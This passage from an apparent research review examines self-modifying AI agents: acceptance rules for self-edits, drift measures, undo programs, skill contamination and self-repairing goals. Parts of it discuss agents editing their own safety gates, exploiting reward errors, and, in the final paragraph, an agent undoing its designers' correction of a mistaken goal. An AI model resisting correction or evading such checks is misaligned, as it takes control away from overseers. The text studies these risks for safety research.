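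The result matters less for systems that do well without worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks, for example, often handle new examples well despite having far more capacity than this theory seems to allow. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may be fine, but the risk builds up when an agent expands its capacity over hundreds of edits. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it proves only that the guarantee disappears and doesn't show that performance on ordinary data gets worse.

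The gates belong to the metacognitive part, one of the five parts the agent can change, so the agent's edits could also alter the gates. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the agent either can't edit the gates or can make only edits that preserve the same cap. Perrier raised the same difficulty about agents that can rewrite the tests by which they recognise themselves.

### Judging an edit by its results

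Many current agents change their harness, which is the prompts, code, tools and procedures around the language model, instead of the model itself. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their harness after failing at a task. An edit made to fix one failure may break something that used to work.

Their measure of change depends only on rewards. Each task has an expected reward between 0 and 1, averaged over the outputs the agent might produce. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. The retained tasks are those the agent already does successfully, and D is the average absolute change in expected reward on them. A task that the agent sometimes fails counts partly as failed and partly as retained.

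A KL limit would treat many harmless edits as drastic. If an agent used to answer "Paris" and now always answers "The capital is Paris", the new output is one it never produced before, so the KL divergence of the new agent from the old one is infinite. But if both answers earn the same reward, D is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, every edit that passes a KL limit of 2δ² (0.005 nats for a δ of 0.05) also keeps D at or below δ, but some edits that keep D at or below δ fail the KL limit.

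The reward-based measure can allow dangerous edits. If the agent solves its tasks as well as before but starts sending users' files to a stranger, D stays at zero unless the reward accounts for this. A KL limit would probably catch the change but would not distinguish it from a new way of phrasing answers.

To decide whether an edit is an improvement, Cai and colleagues split its effect in two:

$$J(\text{new})-J(\text{old})=L+(1-Z)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}[\text{change in reward}]$$

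J is the expected reward over all user tasks. L is the contribution of the tasks the agent had been failing, which equals the failure rate times the average gain on them. In the worst case, every change on the retained tasks is a loss. If D is at most δ, the edit is therefore certain to help when

$$L>(1-Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks, and an edit raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.2. Then L is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If D is at most 0.05, losses on the retained 70% of tasks lower the overall average reward by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the edit still raises it by at least 0.025.

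A real test has to estimate these quantities. Cai and colleagues propose a rule, which they also call Two-Gate, that accepts an edit only if the estimate of L is large enough, the estimate of D is small enough, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after subtracting the possible errors. In the example, if the estimates of L and D could each be off by 0.01 and the failure rate by 0.02, the guaranteed gain shrinks from 0.025 to about 0.007.

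If the chances of error at the separate steps sum to at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of these guaranteed gains. This holds even though each version of the agent proposes the next edit, which makes the steps depend on one another. The agent needs new reference data after each adopted edit because its failures and successes have changed. If the mix of user tasks changes over time, the guarantee shrinks by the accumulated total variation distance between successive mixes.

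The rule compares each version with its predecessor, but losses can't build up as they do with a 1% tolerance, because every adopted edit must improve the agent on the same fixed scale. Keeping the reward fixed also limits the harm if the reward is flawed. If it differs from what the designers want by at most η on any output, the agent can be worse than it appears by at most 2η over the whole chain, however many edits the chain contains. This bound requires the reward to be that accurate on every possible output, including those an agent might find by exploiting the reward's errors.

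Average reward doesn't show how much results on individual tasks change. Cai and colleagues also bound how much the result on an average task can change over a chain by adding up the changes at each step. In the example, the bound starts at 0.3 for an original agent with an expected reward of 0.7, and rises by about 0.33 with every adoption as long as the failure rate stays near 30%. It passes 1 at the third adoption and is uninformative from then on.

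The set of protected tasks also changes over successive edits. If an edit breaks a task the agent used to solve, the next test counts that task among the failures and no longer protects it. The average could therefore keep rising even as the agent loses the ability to do a task that a user relied on the original agent for.

Successful edits also make the next one harder to approve. Under the Two-Gate rule, an agent can't validate further improvement once its expected reward reaches

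$$1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon$$

where ε now stands for the combined estimation error. With a failure rate of 10%, a δ of 0.05 and an error of 0.02, this ceiling is 0.935. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures how much each edit actually lowers reward on the retained tasks, instead of assuming the worst. It can approve edits above the ceiling, but the evaluations become more expensive. In the worst case, the number of test runs has to grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement. In the procedure they analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow with the inverse square of that room, so the total number of runs grows with roughly the inverse fourth power.

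An approved edit can end the chain of self-edits early. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first edit improves the agent's performance but leaves it unable to generate another edit that meets the standard. An agent that demands proof gets stuck in a similar way when it runs out of levels.

The rule was cautious in their experiment. They had an agent propose 288 edits to a harness for solving data-science problems in Python and tested the edits on 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. They then ran the current agent and the candidates again on separate audit tasks, where 95 of the 288 edits met the target of an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.50, but the validation rule had adopted only two edits.

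Not all of the other 93 edits were good, because the audit scores were noisy and the target was loose. With those values, the condition that makes improvement certain holds only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. Further runs also confirmed that at least one rejected edit was an improvement. Its estimated contribution on the validation tasks was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but with so few tasks the lower confidence limit was only 0.038. The experiment tested only single edits, so it provides no evidence about the accumulated guarantee over long chains.

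### Watching for drift from the original

The rules so far compare performance, which leaves open how far the agent's behaviour has moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure this directly with what they call the Goal Drift Index. It compares the agent's latest response with its first response to the same task and combines four kinds of difference:

- meaning, with a weight of 0.38, measured by how far apart the two responses lie in the model's internal representation of text
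- the statistical distribution of recent responses, with a weight of 0.29
- structure, such as length and the use of lists, with a weight of 0.21
- vocabulary, with a weight of 0.12

The weights and threshold come from a small set of trial tasks on which people judged whether a response had drifted. Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the original model so that a series of small changes cannot add up to a large one unnoticed. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44, quality levels off, or the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high. It also stops if a response satisfies none of its constraints, such as a ban on made-up facts.

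The system was tested on 189 tasks using Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It had up to 20 improvement cycles per task.

| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

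Drift rose during the first few cycles and levelled off between the third and the fifth. Gains in quality came with little drift at first and more drift later. Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all the violations. More than half of these were fabrications, and they didn't stop the process because the responses still satisfied some other constraint.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards keep a self-improving system aligned, but they ran no comparison without them, so drift might have levelled off anyway. The average scores are below the threshold, but scores varied enough between tasks (standard deviation 0.12) that some tasks could have exceeded it.

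The paper also contradicts itself on basic results. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. It counts 3,780 cycles in total, or 20 per task, but also reports that most tasks converged after about eight.

The index measures how different two texts are, which has little to do with goals. It registers drift when a model corrects a wrong answer but not when it repeats the same falsehood. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model with a baseline can't reveal a problem the baseline already had.

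It is also doubtful whether the experiment involved self-modification. In each cycle, the model answered, the system scored the answer against a reference solution, and the scores went into a prompt that asked for a better answer. The paper calls the result an improved model, but it describes no change to the model's weights and nothing that carries over from one task to the next. The experiment therefore produced a short series of revised answers for each of the 189 tasks, rather than a long series of modified agents.

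A prompt change can count as self-modification if it lasts. In the agents that Cai and colleagues study, prompts are part of the harness, and an edited prompt applies to every later task, including proposing the next edit. An experiment that kept each revised prompt and asked the original and resulting agents the same questions would show whether the index can detect accumulated drift.

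## Undoing self-modifications

No test catches every harmful edit, so an agent or its overseer will sometimes want to undo one. They can restore a saved copy or make a further modification meant to reverse the first. Restoring a copy returns every part it covers to its exact earlier state, but a reverse modification has to work from what the changed agent still contains, which may not be enough to rebuild the original.

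A loop in Buteau's model has zero endpoint cost, but only on the assumption that it ends exactly at m0. A real agent can return to its old categories or instructions and still differ from the agent it was, so a cyclic chain may still lose something.

Saved copies have drawbacks too. An agent that restores the copy saved before its third edit also loses every later edit, including the good ones. Restoring the agent's code doesn't restore its memory, and restoring a copy of the agent doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

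### Old categories without the old values

Suppose an agent distinguishes four outcomes and values them at 0, 4, 10 and 10. To save memory, it merges the first two into one category and the last two into another. It considers the outcomes in each category equally likely, so it values each category at their average, which is 2 for the first and 10 for the second. Later it needs the finer distinctions again and splits both categories. It has only the category values to work from, so it now values the four outcomes at 2, 2, 10 and 10.

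The agent has its old categories back, and an auditor who compared the lists of categories would find no change. But the agent used to prefer the second outcome to the first by 4 units, and now it is indifferent between them. The last two values are unchanged only because they were equal to begin with. By the data processing inequality, no way of splitting could recover the first two, because 0 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2 all have the same average.

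Repeating the same loop does no further harm, since the averages stay the same, but a different loop can do more. Suppose the agent next merges the first outcome with the third and the second with the fourth. Both categories have a value of 6, so splitting them gives each outcome a value of 6. After two loops, the agent has no preferences among the four outcomes, although their average value has been 6 throughout.

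A short record would have prevented the first loss. If the agent had noted before merging that the second outcome was worth 4 more than the first, it could have worked out both values from their average. This record contains only the information that the merger destroys.

### Translating goals between world-models

The same loss can occur when an agent changes its picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of states it uses to describe its environment. If its goal refers to the old states, the goal is undefined in the new ontology until the agent translates it. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms.

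De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. It looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

In the merging example, φ maps each merged category to each of its two old outcomes with probability one half, so the categories get the values 2 and 10. The return map sends each of the four outcomes to its category, so the outcomes get the values 2, 2, 10 and 10.

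To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give the same result as the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches by KL divergence, adds them up over all actions and both directions, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total, without using the agent's values.

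De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to the other squares, which is the intuitive answer.

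De Blanc also observes that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the initial information. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but the published figures show larger losses in between. An agent that values only the second of the four squares, at 1, returns from the five-square model valuing the second square at 0.85 and the third at 0.14. After five round trips with the same maps, the values would be 0.57 and 0.40. In the other direction, an agent that values only the middle of five squares loses its preference for that square over its neighbours in one trip. It returns from the four-square model valuing each of the three inner squares at about 0.28, because a corridor of four squares has no middle square.

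De Blanc proposes that designers write the goal for one ontology they understand, then use the method to translate it directly into all the others before turning the agent on. The original goal serves as a fixed reference, so the agent never has to translate a translation. This works only for ontologies the designers can describe in advance, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. Designers could also define the goal by the agent's raw observations, which stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a stand-in for the changes the designers want in the world, and the agent might manipulate its observations.

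### Restoring one layer of an agent

An overseer may also undo a change in one part of an agent and overlook its effects elsewhere. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a language-model agent into five layers:

- pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities
- post-training alignment, which shapes its default behaviour
- self-narrative, such as a file that describes the agent's character
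- memory
- changes to the weights while the agent is in use

The self-narrative is the easiest layer to read and restore. A reviewer can read the memories too, but can't easily tell how strongly they will affect later decisions. Changes to the weights are even harder to interpret.

Hysteresis is a change in behaviour that remains after someone has reversed the change that caused it. Tallam measures it by restoring some layers, leaving the deeper ones alone, and comparing the distance from the original agent before and after:

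$$H=\frac{\text{distance from the original after restoring}}{\text{distance from the original before restoring}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the agent behaves like the original again, and a ratio of 1 means that restoring those layers achieved nothing.

The first version of the paper reports a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam replaced the agent's original self-description, which told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, with one that called for short, decisive answers. Users then repeatedly asked for quick recommendations with few caveats, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store. Afterwards, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memories. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's answers to five tasks, such as whether to install an urgent security patch, on a scale from 1 to 7. For decisive style, the original agent scored 2.0, the edited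 agent with memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. The ratio is (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The ratings for thoroughness give 0.94, so the ratio depends a good deal on which quality GPT-4.1 rates.

The experiment didn't include an agent that kept its careful self-description throughout. The users' messages included a request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and such an agent might have stored and followed that request too. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.68 comes from the edit.

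A later version of the paper adds a pilot study with two models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used ten tasks with three random seeds each. Tallam measured how far each response was from the original agent's response to the same task, rather than using a judge. One measure counts the characters that would have to change, and the other, embedding distance, compares numerical representations of their meaning. This time the memories were 50 short questions and answers on general technical topics, unrelated to the tasks.

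| Model | Edited description (embedding distance) | Edited description and memories | Original description restored, memories kept | Hysteresis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.80 |

The last column averages the ratios for the individual tasks, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the average distances. Counting characters gives higher ratios, 0.92 and 0.95, but Tallam gives these less weight because response length affects the measure. GPT-4o mini's average response shrank from 1,580 characters to 318 with the edit and the memories, and grew back to only 575 after the restoration.

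The lower confidence limit of the ratio exceeded 0.30 for both models, the threshold Tallam had set beforehand. But Tallam warns that the result may come from the measure itself. Almost any change to a model's input can considerably change the wording of its response, and the restored agent's input still included 50 items that the original's did not. The three altered agents were all about equally far from the original, which puts the ratio near 1 whatever the reason. Claude Haiku's responses were even further from the original's after the restoration than with the edited description alone.

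The design of the pilot supports this explanation more strongly than Tallam suggests. The 50 items were the same in every run, and none of the tested models had written them. After the restoration, the agent therefore received the original self-description plus those items, the same input that a never-edited agent with the same memories would have received. Nothing in this input could carry over from the edit, so the pilot measures how 50 extra items affect a response, not hysteresis. In the first experiment, by contrast, the edit could have influenced which exchanges the agent stored.

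Tallam plans a larger study of 2,700 responses, in which one group of agents will have its self-description restored and its memory cleared. Tallam notes that these agents receive the same input as the original, so any remaining difference can only be random variation. Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so restoring both the self-description and the memory would have brought back the original agent.

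### Edits that come with their own undo

Memory and prompts are easy to save as a whole. But an agent that has kept working since an edit needs a way to remove that edit and keep everything else. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model can write reliable undo programs for edits to its own harness.

Suppose an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The edited harness contains only the 60, so the agent can't undo the edit unless it recorded the 30 beforehand. It also has to record whether the setting existed before the edit, because if it didn't, undoing the edit means deleting the setting. In EvoUndo, each edit therefore comes with one program that records this information before the edit and another that uses it to undo the edit. A verifier applies the edit and the undo program to many starting states and checks that each state is restored, including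 the parts that the edit had no reason to touch.

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, propose one edit for each of 600 tasks. Of these edits, 122 didn't do what the task required, 281 did and could be undone, and 197 did but failed the undo test. So about 41% of the useful edits had no working undo program. None of the 100 configuration tasks led to such a failure, but 75 of the 100 middleware tasks did. Middleware is a chain of programs that process each request in turn, so an undo program has to restore both which programs are in the chain and their order.

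Sah and colleagues then kept the 197 edits fixed and gave the model up to four attempts to write a better undo program. At first the model could use only basic commands, which cover settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests to models. It repaired none of the 197 using feedback from the verifier.

To find out why, the researchers wrote a fixed procedure that had access to the full earlier state and undid each edit's operations, starting with the last. It could undo 48 of the edits with the basic commands, and 191 with an extended set that also covers middleware order, files, network connections and event listeners (code that runs when something happens). Most of the edits were therefore irreversible only because the basic commands were too limited. The procedure failed on the remaining six because of flaws in how it was written, and Sah and colleagues don't claim that those edits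 are impossible to undo.

The model's own results improved in the same way. When the verifier's feedback listed exactly which parts of the state had not been restored, the model repaired 38 of the 48 edits that the basic commands could handle. With the extended commands and less detailed feedback, it repaired 180 of all 197 edits. With the extended commands and the detailed feedback, it repaired 167, though there was no such drop in a smaller test with another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

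An undo program that works in a few states may fail in others. On 300 new tasks, 16.8% of the verifier's approvals were wrong when it used two test states during development, and none were wrong when it used twenty. But the stricter test also rejected good programs, and the success rate fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Sah and colleagues also compared undo programs with saved copies. In each of the 300 new tasks, the agent made an edit and a legitimate change followed. The aim was to remove the edit and keep the later change.

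| Method | Successes when the second change affected a different part | Successes when it affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Copy of only the parts the edit affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo program written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it wiped out the second change. The partial copy did best, and the undo program never succeeded where the partial copy failed. Sah and colleagues intend undo programs for cases where an agent can't simply save and restore the affected part, but they haven't shown that the programs do better in those cases.

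Even the partial copy failed in almost half the cases where both changes affected the same part. For instance, if the second change adds a program to a middleware chain, restoring the old chain may remove that program. These tests involved only one later change, and an agent that has made fifty changes since the faulty edit would probably find it much harder to separate that edit from the rest.

Systems like these can't undo every effect. EvoUndo doesn't model programs that the harness doesn't control or services run by other companies. Sah and colleagues say that irreversible effects call for compensation instead. For example, an agent that has paid the wrong supplier can't undo the payment, but it can ask for a refund.

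### Skills that outlive their source

Later changes can also inherit faults from earlier ones. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that records what it learns as "skills", short pieces of advice that it reads before every later task. The agent can also see its existing skills when it writes new ones, so bad advice can spread to new skills with no record of where it came from.

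The agent went through five rounds of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult, automatically graded tasks. It kept every skill it wrote.

| Round | Skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Shang and colleagues put the peak in performance at 105 skills, but they measured performance only once per round, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 68 and 141. The confidence intervals are about 30 percentage points wide, so chance could account for much of the rise and fall. They accept that comparisons between single rounds are weak evidence and rely on the overall shape of the curve.

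They then tried to repair the final collection by removing the eight skills they had identified as the sources of the harm, but this recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since the peak. Also removing the skills descended from those eight recovered another 5.0 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had led the agent to write two more, on merging and on rebasing. After the researchers removed the original, the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks because it had the other two. A real agent would also struggle to find the descendants, since skill libraries don't usually record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one.

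Anyone who had saved the 105 skills from the third round could reload them, and the agent should then solve about 62% of the tasks again. Shang and colleagues showed that deleting skills from the collection of 179 doesn't have the same effect, but they go too far when they call the contamination irreversible and write that no later operation can restore the earlier state.

Inherited faults may not be the only reason. After the eight deletions, the agent still had 171 skills to read before each task, and so much advice might distract it even if all of it were sound. Deleting 74 skills at random, to get back to 105, would help separate the two explanations. An agent that tested each skill before using it ended with 37 skills and solved 72% of the tasks, but this fits either explanation because its collection was both cleaner and smaller. The harm also depends on the type of task. On a benchmark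 where each task needs only one command, the agent with all 179 skills solved 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for an agent with three basic handwritten skills.

### Goals that restore themselves

Faulty advice can survive deletion because other parts of the agent have absorbed it. A goal worth keeping might survive in the same way. Goertzel's July 2026 blog post *Goals That Grow Back* distinguishes three ways for an agent to have a goal. A goal is stored if a sentence somewhere in the agent expresses it. It is stable if the agent doesn't drift away from it when deliberately changing itself. It is possessed if, after someone deleted the sentence, the agent's ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would rebuild the goal, and it would again control what the agent does.

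The middle category comes from Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), which proposed goals about goals. These would keep a self-modifying system's goals stable or control how fast they change. The 2026 post extends the idea beyond chosen changes to damage the system undergoes, such as forgetting or tampering.

Goertzel imagines a measure of how far a system is from securely having its goal. A system possesses its goal only if normal operation lowers this measure and damage raises it only in proportion to the size of the damage. Whether many small changes add up then depends on how much repair takes place between them. Suppose each change adds at most 0.1 to the measure, and repair removes half of the total before the next change. If the measure starts at zero, it can never exceed 0.2, however many changes are made.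 If repair removes only a tenth of the total each time, the limit is 1.0. But if repair removes a fixed 0.08 per change, the measure can rise by 0.02 with every change, without limit. A system can therefore tolerate larger changes if it allows more time for repair between them.

Goertzel argues that neither this kind of repair nor an acceptance rule is enough alone. A rule that checks every deliberate edit doesn't prevent memories from slowly fading. A goal that can regrow may still be lost if a single approved edit is too large.

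So far this is theory, and the post reports no experiment in which anyone deleted a goal and watched it return. Goertzel writes that the mathematics is done and that experiments will follow soon. The experiments would damage copies of an agent in controlled ways, for example by deleting the statement of a goal or the memories behind it, and measure how long the goal took to recover. While working on the theory, Goertzel discussed it with a group of software agents called OmegaClaw, running on a laptop. Goertzel's view that OmegaClaw agents can already possess goals is untested. The post's examples of recovery from brain injury concern lost abilities such as sight, and may be weak evidence about goals.

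An agent can also regrow a goal only from what survives the damage. If someone deletes the statement of a goal but leaves the memories that support it, the agent may be able to work the goal out again. If the memories are gone too, the agent can't tell the old goal from others that fit the remaining evidence equally well. Goertzel requires only that the regrown goal have roughly the same effects as the old one, so small differences could accumulate over many cycles of damage and repair unless the agent checks each result against the original.

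A reader commenting on Goertzel's post objects that the dial measures only movement away from the current goal, and doesn't show whether that movement is damage or a justified correction. An agent with a deeply rooted but mistaken goal could treat its designers' correction as damage and undo it. To remove such a goal, an overseer would have to find every memory and habit that supports it, or restore a copy of the agent from before it acquired the goal.
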